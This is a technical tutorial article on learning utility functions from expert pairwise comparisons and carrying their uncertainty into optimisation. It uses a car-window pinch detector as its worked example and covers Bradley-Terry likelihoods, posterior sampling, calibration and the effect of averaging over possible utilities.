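# Optimising a Utility Function Learned from Expert Comparisons: Carrying Its Uncertainty to the Decision and Dealing with Biased Samples

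## From expert comparisons to an optimised decision

Preference-based optimisation is a way of choosing the best option when only a person's judgement can determine which is better. An expert compares outcomes two at a time and records which is better. An analyst uses these answers to estimate a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the expert prefers. An optimisation program (the optimiser) then searches for the option with the highest number. Engineers use the approach to tune machines, and internet companies use it to weigh the results of experiments on their users. Developers of language models use it to train a model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, which is their name for a utility function learned from human comparisons.

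### A running case

Suppose an engineer has to set the pinch detector of a car window, which stops the window and reverses it when a hand is in the way. The engineer can adjust several settings, such as the motor current at which the window reverses. Making the detector more sensitive reduces the force on a trapped hand, but also makes the window reverse more often when nothing is there. Tests measure the force on the trapped object at the moment of reversal and the number of false reversals per thousand closings. The figures in this example are invented, but *Efficient Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Historical Examples* (Khan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) learned a utility function for an actual pinch detector with 15 settings and nine measured outcomes.

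The work has four steps:

1. The engineer puts settings x into a test rig or simulator, which returns the measured outcomes y = f(x).
2. The expert goes through pairs of past outcomes and marks the better one in each pair.
3. The analyst chooses a family of utility functions g(p, y), where p stands for adjustable parameters, and looks for values of p that agree with the expert's answers.
4. The optimiser searches for the settings x with the highest g(p, f(x)).

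The expert judges outcomes without having to consider motor currents. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, give two reasons for modelling f and g separately. Separate models can predict better than a single model of preferences over settings, and the expert can judge outcomes that no test has yet produced. The engineer can also reuse g when the next car has a different motor, which changes f.

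### Why comparisons and not a formula

The utility function has to be learned because the engineer cannot write down how many false reversals a reduction of ten newtons is worth. Lin and colleagues note that decision-makers often cannot state such a trade-off in full. One alternative is to compute the Pareto front, which contains every design that cannot improve on one outcome without losing on another, and let the expert pick from this list. But Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning*, note that with more than three outcomes the list can become very long, and the expert usually cares about only a part of it.

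The engineer could also ask the expert for scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested scoring against direct comparison in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each experiment, 100 people either gave a number for every item or picked the larger of two. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For distances between cities, 46% of the comparisons derived from numbers were wrong, against 17% of the direct ones. For the share of a box that a circle fills, 18% and 6% were wrong. Direct comparison had the lower error rate and the shorter median time in all seven tasks, though sometimes only slightly. For advertising taglines, which have no right answer, the researchers counted disagreements instead and found rates of 31% for comparisons derived from numbers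 and 29% for direct ones.

These were paid strangers answering mostly questions of fact, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how an expert would weigh trade-offs. Scores are also unreliable because some people score more generously than others, and one person's standard may drift over time. Experts probably have the same problem.

A comparison provides little information because it has only two possible answers. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, therefore use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to sort a large pool roughly, and comparisons to put the close contenders in order. They treat these ratings as possibly cheaper than comparisons. This does not contradict Shah and colleagues, who timed people giving numbers rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

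### The Bradley-Terry likelihood

A utility function represents an expert's preferences if it gives outcome A a higher number than outcome B exactly when the expert prefers A to B. Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, gives two conditions that preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them. First, if the expert prefers A to B, they do not also prefer B to A. Second, if the expert does not prefer A to C and does not prefer C to B, they do not prefer A to B.

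Real answers are less tidy, and the same engineer may judge the same close pair differently on two days. Analysts therefore model the probability of each answer. In a random utility model, each outcome's utility receives a random disturbance at the moment of judging, and the expert picks the outcome with the higher total. If the difference between the two disturbances follows the logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. If it follows the normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, treat both as special cases of one scheme. The Bradley-Terry formula is

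P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g(p, A) − g(p, B))))

Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

For the pinch detector, take the simple utility function

g(p, y) = −p₁ × force − p₂ × false reversals

with the force in tens of newtons. Design A reverses at 60 newtons and has 4 false reversals per thousand closings; design B reverses at 80 newtons and has 1. With p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.5, A has a utility of −8 and B of −8.5. The probability that the expert prefers A is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62. With p₂ = 1 the utilities are −10 and −9, and the probability falls to 0.27. If the expert does prefer A, that answer is evidence for the lower weight on false reversals, since it is 2.3 times as probable under p₂ = 0.5 as under p₂ = 1.

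Assuming the answers are independent, the likelihood of a whole record is the product of such probabilities, one for each comparison. A point estimate is a single utility function that the optimiser treats as correct, usually the one whose p makes this product largest. Astudillo and Frazier call fitting one function and then optimising it the "point-estimate approach", and warn that errors in the fit can lead to a poor design. The alternative is to keep a posterior, the probability distribution over possible utility functions given the comparisons, which analysts usually approximate by drawing random samples.

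### What comparisons fix and what they leave free

Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome changes no probability in the model, because only the difference between utilities enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that the scores of reward models therefore have meaning only relative to one another. Shah and colleagues fix the zero point by requiring the utilities to sum to zero. This convention does not affect which design is best, but it does matter for an absolute question, such as whether the best design is good enough to sell. Comparisons between designs cannot answer that question unless the expert has also compared designs with not selling at all.

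The noise in the answers sets the unit of utility. In a more general form of the model, the analyst divides the difference in utility by a noise parameter s before applying the formula. Doubling both s and all the utilities leaves every probability unchanged, so the comparisons fix differences only relative to the noise. A difference of 0.5 with s = 1 means only that the expert picks the better outcome 62% of the time. Liu and colleagues equivalently multiply the difference by a reliability parameter β. For the same difference of 0.5, a careful judge with β = 2 would pick the better outcome 73% of the time, and a hasty one with β = 0.5 would pick it 56% of the time.

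The analyst has to leave either the range of g or the value of s free. If all values of g lie between 0 and 1 and the analyst fixes s at 1, the model can never give an answer a probability above 73%, however obvious the comparison.

Noise in the expert's answers is useful because how often an answer flips indicates the size of the difference in utility between two outcomes. If the expert never erred, the comparisons would reveal only the order of the outcomes, and any function with the same order would fit them equally well. Inferring the size of a difference this way is sound only if mistakes become rarer as the gap widens. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025), answer errors are often related to the gap in utility. Benavoli lists other sources of inconsistency that fit this assumption less well. People may be unable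 to discern small differences at all, or they may have several conflicting utilities. For example, an engineer who thinks of injuries one day and customer complaints the next has two utility functions, and no single g describes both.

Comparisons also give no information about anything that does not vary within the pairs. If the two designs in every pair have the same number of false reversals, p₂ stays unknown however many pairs the expert judges. Ge and colleagues prove that, for linear utility functions, an analyst who cannot choose the pairs can still learn efficiently to predict the answers to further pairs of the same sort, provided the expert makes no mistakes. For many distributions of pairs, however, the analyst cannot efficiently recover the weights, even from these error-free answers. If the analyst can choose the pairs, recovery becomes efficient, even with noisy answers. This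 matters for optimisation because an optimiser often moves to outcomes unlike the recorded ones, where its results depend on the weights being right.

### Where error enters

Error can enter the pipeline at five points:

- The expert has made few comparisons. Thirty past designs yield 435 pairs, but if the expert ranked the thirty designs once and a program read the pairs off the ranking, the record holds far fewer than 435 independent judgements.
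- The answers are noisy. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues the error rate of direct comparisons ran from 6% to 40% in the tasks with a known right answer.
- The model is misspecified, which means that the family g(p, y) does not contain the expert's true utility function. Suppose that forces below 60 newtons are harmless and the expert is indifferent among them. With p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.5, the linear function above still treats a cut from 60 to 40 newtons as worth four extra false reversals per thousand closings. The expert would refuse that trade.
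- The sample is unrepresentative: the recorded pairs differ from those that matter for the choice.
- The model of f is imperfect. Engineers can rarely test every setting, so the optimiser works with a simulator or, as in the work of Lin and colleagues, with a statistical model of f estimated from a limited number of trials. If the simulator omits the stiffness of a cold rubber seal, even a perfect g will rank the settings wrongly.

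Some of this error is random. It depends on which answers the experts happened to give, and more data of the same kind reduces it. As a rule, four times as many comparisons halve the typical error in the estimated utilities. This matches the bounds that Shah and colleagues derive for the Thurstone model, where the squared error for a fixed set of items is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons.

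Systematic error does not shrink as comparisons are added. A linear function cannot bend at 60 newtons, however many comparisons it is fitted to. The fit settles on the linear function that best matches the recorded pairs, so the result depends on which pairs were selected. With more comparisons, the posterior narrows around the wrong function.

Noisy answers mainly cause random error, but a wrong model of the noise can cause systematic error. Liu and colleagues warn, for example, that ignoring differences between judges can bias the estimate. Errors in f can also be random or systematic. Repeated tests average out scatter in the measurements, but they don't correct for a physical effect that f leaves out.

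### Sampling bias and response bias

Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the comparisons on record and those that matter for the decision. An engineering department may keep the settings that went into production and discard the failed trials, which Khan and colleagues regard as usual. Every pinch detector on record then reverses at a moderate force and gives few false alarms. Even if the expert judges every pair of these detectors correctly, the record will contain nothing about a detector that presses with 150 newtons.

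Response bias is a systematic error in the expert's judgements, whatever the expert compares. Suppose the expert favours the result on the left of the page by one unit of utility, and the test report always prints the newer design there. The newer design is truly better by 0.5, so an unbiased expert would pick it 62% of the time. This expert picks it 82% of the time, and the fitted difference in utility is 1.5. An expert's generosity does not cause this error, because it raises both utilities equally and cancels in the comparison, although it would not cancel in a set of scores from several experts.

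The two biases need different remedies. If the expert judged the same pairs again without favouring the left, the answers affected by response bias would change, but the department's files would still have a gap. Adding failed trials would fill that gap but would not correct the response bias.

Liu and colleagues stress that the relevant error is the one at the option the optimiser selects. A utility function can be accurate on average over the recorded comparisons but badly wrong at that option. The engineer therefore needs to know whether using the whole posterior would lead to a different pinch detector than using the single best-fitting utility function. If the past designs in the files are a biased sample, the engineer also needs to know how that bias affects the settings the optimiser picks.

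## Computing a distribution over possible utility functions

To compute a posterior, the analyst needs a family of utility functions, the recorded comparisons and a prior, which is the probability of each function before the expert has answered anything. Using Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies each function's prior probability by the likelihood of the recorded answers under that function, then divides the results by their total so that they sum to one.

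### A posterior by hand

Suppose each outcome has two measured qualities, a and b, and its utility is 5 × (w a + (1 − w) b). The analyst does not know the weight w and treats 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as its only possible values, all equally likely. The expert first prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), then prefers (0, 0.6) to (0.4, 0).

In the first comparison the preferred outcome leads by 5 × (2w − 1), which is −3, 0 or 3 for the three weights. In the second it leads by 3 − 5w, which is 2, 0.5 or −1. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these differences into probabilities:

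| w | Probability of first answer | Probability of second answer | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.881 | 0.042 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.311 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.256 | 0.42 |

The products sum to 0.609. The equal priors cancel, so dividing each product by this total gives the posterior. After the first answer alone, w = 0.8 had a probability of 0.64, and the second answer moved much of that probability to w = 0.5.

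The posterior also predicts the expert's further answers. If the expert compared (1, 0) with (0, 1) again, the most probable weight, 0.5, would give each answer a probability of 50%. Averaging over all three weights gives (1, 0) a probability of 0.07 × 0.05 + 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.95 ≈ 66%.

Listing every candidate utility function becomes impractical as the number of outcomes grows. The pinch detector of Khan and colleagues has nine outcomes, so allowing ten possible values for each weight gives a billion combinations. Analysts therefore approximate the posterior.

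### Markov chain sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo replaces the list with a random walk that visits each utility function in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step, a program proposes a random move and computes the product of prior and likelihood at the old and new values. If the product is higher at the new value, the walk moves there. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. In the example, a walk at w = 0.8 always accepts a move to 0.5. From 0.5 it accepts a move to 0.8 with probability 0.82 and a move to 0.2 with probability 0.13. In the long run it spends 51% of its steps at 0.5.

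The analyst supplies the prior, the likelihood and the comparisons, and gets back a list of parameter settings, each of which defines a complete utility function. Each step requires computing the likelihood of all the comparisons, and a run usually takes thousands of steps. This takes little computation if the utility function has only a handful of weights, but a lot if it is a neural network.

A walk that stops too early still reflects its starting point. The usual check is to start several walks far apart and compute R-hat, which compares the variation across all the walks with the variation within each one. R-hat approaches 1 when the walks cover the same region, and a common rule is to require a value below 1.01. It can still meet this threshold when every walk has missed the same region.

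Even a walk that has converged may give a posterior of little use. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* reports a test with the utility function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, true weights of 1 and 2, and error-free answers. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so a well-informed posterior should show a correlation near 1 between them. With independent normal priors, the correlation was 0.75 after 20 comparisons, 0.85 after 40 and 0.95 only after about 100. Maximum likelihood came close to the right ratio with 20 comparisons. When the researchers sampled a neural network's weights, those in the last layer were still close to their prior after 100 comparisons, and the fit became good only with 2,000.

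The researchers blame the independent priors, which conflict with data that determine only the relation between the weights. If they are right, the sampler may have described the posterior correctly, and R-hat would not have shown a problem. Fixing the scale in advance removes part of the conflict. The hand-worked example fixes it with the factor of 5 and weights that sum to one.

### Gaussian processes

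A Gaussian process is a prior over functions that does not require a fixed formula for the utility function. Under this prior, the utilities of any finite set of outcomes have a joint normal distribution. The analyst chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the utilities of two outcomes vary together, usually so that similar outcomes have similar utilities. The likelihood is commonly the probit, Φ((g(A) − g(B)) / s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the noise parameter. Its curve is very close to the logistic curve.

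The resulting posterior is not normal, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. Benavoli also describes an exact alternative, which recognises that the posterior is a skew Gaussian process and samples from it efficiently without discarding any samples.

The output is a mean and a variance for the utility of every outcome, including outcomes that nobody has judged. With the usual kernels, the variance returns to its prior value far from the judged outcomes. Computing time grows with the cube of the amount of data and memory with its square, though approximations based on a small set of representative points make the time grow only linearly. The standard model cannot easily use the knowledge that less force on a trapped hand is never worse. A kernel that assumes too much smoothness also makes the variance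 too small.

### Ensembles and last-layer methods

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same comparisons. The work on monotonic networks uses eight small neural networks that start from different random weights. Training penalises a network whenever its utility for the preferred outcome does not exceed its utility for the other by a set margin. The researchers force all connection weights to be positive, so utility can only rise with each outcome. Khan and colleagues build the same restriction into their family of utility functions. Each network has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so the researchers shift and rescale the outputs before comparing them.

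The result is eight utility functions, and their disagreement is the measure of uncertainty. Training them takes eight runs, which can be done in parallel. Developers of language models also train ensembles of reward models, to keep an optimiser from exploiting a single model's errors.

This procedure has neither a prior nor a likelihood, so the eight functions are not guaranteed to resemble draws from a posterior. They differ only because training began at different points, and they can all make the same mistake where the record is misleading. The correlations they imply between the utilities of different outcomes may also be unreliable. With noisy answers, the researchers generally chose better questions when they treated the utilities of two outcomes as independent, possibly because the networks had learned false correlations from wrong answers.

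The researchers compared the ensemble with a Gaussian process and with variational inference, which fits a simple distribution over a network's weights by optimisation. On six test problems, each method received 10 or 20 comparisons and then predicted the true preference in new pairs. The second-to-last column gives the average probability that each method assigned to the correct answer.

| Method | Correct predictions | Average probability of the correct answer | Computing time |
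|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 82–92% | 0.62–0.67 | 0.3–0.5 seconds |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 86–96% | 0.86–0.95 | 3.5–5.6 seconds |
| Variational inference | 84–94% | 0.73–0.91 | 61–124 seconds |

The spread from variational inference depended on a factor that the researchers set by hand to 0.00001 to balance the prior against the comparisons.

An option that takes less computation is to train one network, freeze everything except its last layer, and compute a posterior for that layer alone. The frozen part turns an outcome y into a list of features φ(y), and the utility is a weighted sum of them. The difference between two utilities applies the same weights to φ(A) − φ(B), so the analyst needs only a Bayesian logistic regression, usually with the Laplace approximation. A thousand features require one matrix with a thousand rows and columns. The method suits reward models,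 whose last layer typically turns a long list of features into a single score. Its weakness is that it treats the features as known, so if the frozen part ignores a quality that matters, the posterior won't reflect any uncertainty about that quality.

### Keeping every function that fits the answers

Many interactive systems keep every utility function consistent with all the answers and discard the rest, without assigning probabilities. They often then choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the remaining set (minimax regret). In the example, suppose w may take any value from 0 to 1. The first answer requires w to be at least 0.5 and the second requires it to be at most 0.6, so the values from 0.5 to 0.6 remain.

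This fails when an answer is mistaken. An expert whose true weight is 0.8 gives that second answer 27% of the time. The system then discards 0.8 for good, and later correct answers can only shrink the remaining set or empty it. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* that the resulting recommendation may be "abysmal". The set-based approach is a limiting case of the Bayesian one. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga note in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* that the probit likelihood becomes a strict rule of consistency when its noise parameter shrinks to zero.

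Escamocher and colleagues keep the simplicity of sets but tolerate the expert's errors. They draw many weight vectors at random, count how many of the expert's answers each one contradicts, and keep those that contradict at most k more answers than the best one. If the expert errs with a constant probability of 10% and a wrong weight vector disagrees with the true one on 20 of the questions, the wrong vector contradicts 16 more answers than the true one on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The method needs no prior probabilities, and the researchers chose it because Bayesian updating was too slow for live use.

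Counting mistakes discards information, however. In the example, w = 0.2 and w = 0.8 each contradict one answer, so they are equally plausible by that count. The posterior gives them 0.07 and 0.42, because an expert is much less likely to choose the worse option when its utility is lower by 3 than when it is lower by 1.

### The role of the prior

If the analyst had begun with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three weights, the same two answers would have given posterior probabilities of 0.17, 0.65 and 0.18. More comparisons reduce the influence of the prior, except on qualities that do not vary within the recorded pairs. A function with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the expert says.

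A prior can also include an assumption that the analyst never intended. In *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, Dias and Vetschera examine a form of decision analysis that draws random utility functions and reports how often each option comes first. A simple way to draw one is to generate one random number for each recorded level of an attribute, sort the numbers and assign them to the levels in order. Each step from one level to the next then adds the same utility on average, however small the step. One attribute in the paper has levels 0, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 17, 25, 35, 50, 75 and 100. If the lowest level has a utility of 0 and the highest a utility of 1, level 12 receives 0.45 on average, although it is only 12% of the way from the lowest level to the highest.

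Levels that cluster at the bottom therefore produce mostly concave functions, in which each further unit adds less utility, while levels that cluster at the top produce mostly convex ones, in which each further unit adds more. In simulations with 100 strongly skewed levels, nearly every function had the same type of curvature. Adding evenly spaced artificial levels removes the bias but makes all the functions nearly straight and nearly alike.

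Dias and Vetschera's remedy is to start from the middle of the range instead of the bottom. Their basic procedure draws the utility there first, anywhere between the utilities of the two ends, then does the same at the middle of each half, and so on. To avoid computing utilities for levels that do not occur, they also split at recorded levels, picking isolated levels more often than crowded ones. A recorded level is rarely exactly in the middle of its interval. To correct for this, the program chooses with equal probability whether to place the new point above or below the straight line between the interval's ends, then draws its position at random within that part. This version did well at both avoiding bias and producing varied functions. A version that always split at the recorded level nearest the middle avoided bias slightly better, but its functions varied less.

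The choice of sampling method can reverse a ranking. Dias and Vetschera ranked the university systems of 20 countries on four equally weighted attributes, using 10,000 random functions for each attribute. The United Kingdom came first in about 76% of cases and Germany in 24% with the simple method, but the corrected method put the United Kingdom first in 24% and Germany in 76%. The United Kingdom scored well but below Germany on two attributes, and the concave functions drawn by the simple method gave that gap almost no value.

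This exercise used no expert comparisons, so the result depended on the prior and the equal weights. The corrected method is unbiased only in the sense that it favours neither concave nor convex functions, which is itself an assumption. If the analyst knows that the expert values each further improvement less than the last, a prior of concave functions is better, and Dias and Vetschera give a version of the method that draws only concave functions.

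A similar error can occur when sampling weights. Escamocher and colleagues point out that drawing each weight between 0 and 1 and then dividing the weights by their sum produces too many vectors with nearly equal weights.

### Estimating the size of the response error

The factor of 5 in the example was also an assumption. It states how consistently the expert answers, and changing it changes the posterior from the same two answers:

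| Factor | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (more errors) | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 10 (fewer errors) | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Unknown, all three equally likely | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

A factor of 2.5 changes even the most probable weight. The last row shows the result of treating the factor as another unknown and averaging over it.

*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) estimates the expert's response error together with the utility function. The expert chooses between lotteries, and the probability of choosing W over Y is the logistic function of (E[u(W)] − E[u(Y)]) / s, where E[u(W)] is the average utility of W's possible payoffs and s is the noise level. Since choices determine utility only relative to the noise, Chen and Liu by convention give the lowest payoff a utility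 of 0 and the highest a utility of 1. They also require the utility function to be increasing and concave, with a limited slope.

Searching for u and s directly is awkward because u is divided by s. Chen and Liu therefore search for u/s and 1/s. This makes the task a convex program, where any local optimum is also a global one. A function made of straight segments between the payoffs in the lotteries fits as well as any other, so the program needs only one utility value for each payoff. Dividing u/s by 1/s recovers the utility function.

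The estimate of s can end up at either extreme. If no permitted utility function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, s becomes infinite and the choices look like coin flips. If one function explains every answer, s falls to a lower bound the analyst set beforehand. This can easily happen with a short record, and the estimate then depends more on the bound than on the expert's answers. Asking some questions twice helps, because the repeat rate indicates how noisy the answers are. An expert who picks the better option 89% of the time repeats the earlier answer 80% of the time. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people are about 75–85% consistent in risky choices.

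Their method still returns a point estimate, the best-fitting pair of u and s. An analyst can carry the uncertainty further by giving s a prior and sampling it along with the other parameters.

### Calibration

A posterior is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Among all comparisons in which the model gives one answer a 70% chance, the expert should give that answer about 70% of the time. If the expert gives it 90% of the time, the model is underconfident, and if the expert gives it 55% of the time, the model is overconfident.

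To test this, the analyst sets aside some comparisons, computes the posterior from the others and predicts each held-out answer by averaging over the posterior, as in the 66% above. The analyst then groups the predictions by their stated probability and compares that probability with the share of correct predictions in each group. The groups have to be large, because with 25 comparisons at a predicted 70%, chance alone moves the observed share by about nine percentage points either way. The held-out answers must also not be implied by the remaining comparisons. They often are if the expert ranked thirty designs and a program derived the pairs, so in that case the analyst should set aside whole designs instead. When data are scarce, the analyst can use leave-one-out testing, which means predicting each answer from all the others. Benavoli and colleagues approximate it from a single set of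 posterior samples, which avoids refitting the model for every answer.

The comparison of Gaussian processes and ensembles above uses the average probability given to the correct answer, a score that rewards overconfidence. A model that predicts 90% of answers correctly scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, if it assigns 90% probability to each prediction, but 0.90 if it assigns 100%. The average logarithm of the probability does not reward overconfidence, because its expected value is highest when the assigned probabilities are the true ones.

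A model that always assigns probability 1 to its predictions gives the correct answer an average probability equal to its share of correct predictions. The ensemble's average was within 0.01 of its share on all six problems, so it may have assigned probabilities near 1 to almost all its predictions, including the wrong ones. The Gaussian process was clearly underconfident. On one problem it was right 90% of the time but gave the correct answer an average probability of only 0.62. The researchers attribute this mainly to the arbitrary scale of utility.

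The spread of utility functions can be wrong even when predictions of the expert's answers are well calibrated. A prediction of 66% can come from uncertainty about the utility function or from noise in the expert's answers, so overestimating the noise can hide a posterior that is too narrow. Repeating questions helps distinguish the two because it shows the noise directly.

A misspecified model can produce a posterior that is both narrow and wrong. Suppose the expert answers each of the two questions in the example 20 times and gives the same answer to a question every time. The posterior then gives w = 0.5 a probability of 98%. But if w were 0.5, both answers to the first question would be equally likely, and the chance of 20 identical answers would be about one in a million. An expert with a weight of 0.55 who hardly ever errs would answer exactly this way, but the analyst's family contains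 no such function. Bayes' rule only compares members of the family with one another, so nearly all the probability goes to the one that fits least badly. An optimiser choosing between (1, 0) and (0, 1.1) would then pick (0, 1.1), although the expert prefers (1, 0).

A held-out test would expose this error, because the model predicts 50% for an answer that the expert always gives. But the test only detects errors on comparisons like those on record. A model can pass every test on past pinch detectors and still assign a high probability to the wrong answer about one that presses with 150 newtons.

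## When averaging over possible utilities changes the choice

An optimiser needs one number for each option, but a posterior gives every option many possible utilities. The usual way to reduce uncertain values to one number is to average them, weighted by their probabilities. Decision analysts traditionally averaged over uncertain events but treated the utility function as known. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013) instead treats a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable with its own probability density.

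Chajewska and Koller's example is prenatal testing. An outcome combines the test used, the health of the fetus, whether the pregnancy is lost, what the parents know and whether a later pregnancy succeeds. This gives 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so a full interview would take more than six hours. Chajewska and Koller therefore start from a database of other people's utility functions, some of them incomplete. They fit a mixture of normal distributions to it, with one distribution for each group of people with similar preferences. They use this mixture as the prior for the next patient's utility function.

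### Three scores for the same option

Khan, Dietrich and Wirth (2022), in *Efficient Utility Function Learning for Multi-Objective Parameter Optimization with Prior Knowledge*, discuss three scores that an optimiser could maximise:

- The best-fit score, g(p_best, y), uses the parameters that agree best with the recorded answers.
- The mean-parameter score, g(p̄, y), averages each parameter over the posterior and puts the averages into the formula.
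- The mean utility, E[g(p, y)], is the average of the option's utilities under all the posterior draws.

They choose the mean utility. The best fit usually overfits a small dataset, and the mean parameters are just another point estimate.

The example with two answers in the previous section shows how the best-fit score can lead to the wrong choice. There the weight w was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with probabilities of 0.07, 0.51 and 0.42, and the utility was 5 × (w a + (1 − w) b). Suppose the optimiser has to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1.1). At the most probable weight, 0.5, their utilities are 2.5 and 2.75, so it picks (0, 1.1). At the average weight, 0.606, they are 3.03 and 2.17, so it picks (1, 0). The best-fit score uses only the most probable weight, so it doesn't reflect that 0.8 was nearly as probable as 0.5, while 0.2 was very improbable.

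Averaging the utilities under the three weights also gives 3.03 and 2.17. This agreement with the mean-parameter score is no coincidence.

### Why linear utilities need only the mean

Suppose the utility function is linear in its parameters:

g(p, y) = p₁φ₁(y) + … + p_kφ_k(y)

Here φ₁ to φ_k are known functions of the outcome. For any given outcome they are fixed numbers, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Therefore

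E[g(p, y)] = E[p₁]φ₁(y) + … + E[p_k]φ_k(y) = g(p̄, y)

The proof holds for a posterior of any shape, including one that is skewed, has several peaks or contains strong correlations. A risk-neutral optimiser, which maximises mean utility, needs only the k averages, so a narrow posterior and a wide one with the same mean lead to the same choice. When the outcome f(x) is also uncertain, the result still holds as long as the errors in f and p are independent, although uncertainty about f can then affect the choice.

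The result requires the utility function to be linear in the parameters, but the function can be nonlinear in the outcomes. This covers a reward model with a posterior over only its last layer, because its utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. Under the Laplace approximation, the mean of that posterior is also its peak, so averaging over the posterior leads to the same choice as using the most probable weights.

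The two scores can also lead to the same choice without being equal. One of Astudillo and Frazier's test problems has the utility −‖y − θ‖², which falls with the squared distance from an unknown ideal outcome θ. Its average over the posterior is −‖y − θ̄‖² minus the variance of θ, where θ̄ is the posterior mean. The variance is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. More generally, the two scores lead to the same choice whenever the difference in utility between any two options is linear in the parameters.

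The result fails if the distance is not squared. Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues (2021), in *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison*, model a hearing-aid user whose utility falls with the plain distance from an ideal setting. Suppose there is one setting to adjust, and its ideal value is 0.2 with probability 0.6 and 0.8 with probability 0.4. Choosing the average ideal, 0.44, gives a mean utility of −0.29, while choosing 0.2 gives −0.24. The optimiser should therefore choose the more probable ideal rather than the average.

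### A benefit that saturates

Improving an engineering outcome often adds value only until the outcome reaches some level. In the utility functions of Khan and colleagues, each measured outcome contributes an amount that rises from 0 to 1 over a range of length d and then stays constant. The utility is a weighted sum of these amounts, which is linear in the weights but not in d.

For the pinch detector, let y be the reduction in force, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefit is min(1, y/d), so reducing the force by more than d adds no further benefit. False reversals lower the utility by c for each unit of y. The expert's answers leave two equally probable values of d, 0.4 and 0.8.

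With d fixed at its average of 0.6, each unit of y adds 1.67 to the benefit until y reaches 0.6, after which more y adds nothing. The optimiser therefore picks y = 0.6 whether c is 0.5 or 0.7.

Averaged over the two values of d, the benefit rises by 1.875 per unit up to 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.8 it rises only if d is 0.8, so the average slope drops to 0.625. Beyond 0.8 it is flat. To maximise the mean utility, the optimiser should go on to 0.8 if c is below 0.625 and otherwise stop at 0.4.

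| Reduction y | Mean utility at c = 0.5 | Mean utility at c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.550 | **0.470** |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.455 |
| 0.8 | **0.600** | 0.440 |

The choice changes because the two possible mistakes lead to different losses, which the average value of d does not reflect. With c = 0.5, choosing 0.8 when 0.4 would have been enough loses 0.2. Choosing 0.4 when 0.8 was needed forgoes a benefit of 0.5 but saves 0.2, for a net loss of 0.3, so it is better to err on the high side. With c = 0.7, the losses are 0.28 and 0.22, so it is better to err on the low side.

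The best-fit score also leaves them out. If d = 0.4 has a probability of 55%, maximising that score gives 0.4 at either cost. Maximising the mean utility gives 0.8 whenever c is below 1.25 times the probability that d is 0.8. That probability is now 45%, which puts the limit at 0.56, so the choice at c = 0.5 is still 0.8.

In the original example, averaging moves the chosen setting a long way but raises the mean utility by only 0.025 or 0.015. A later section gives the gains measured on engineering benchmarks. Averaging does not penalise uncertainty in itself, so an option whose utility is equally likely to be 0 or 1 scores the same as one whose utility is certain to be 0.5.

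### The problem of scale

Multiplying every utility in a single utility function by ten does not change its ranking of the options. But doing this to only one posterior draw can change which option has the highest average utility. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and three equally probable draws. A's utility is 1 higher than B's in two draws and 5 lower in the third. A's average lead is (1 + 1 − 5) / 3 = −1, so B has the higher average utility. If the analyst first rescales each draw so that its worst option has a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1, A's average lead becomes (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1/3, so A has the higher average utility.

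Boutilier (2003) calls the average over possible utility functions "expected expected utility" and warns that decisions based on it are sensitive to how the utility function is represented. He uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when such decisions are sensible.

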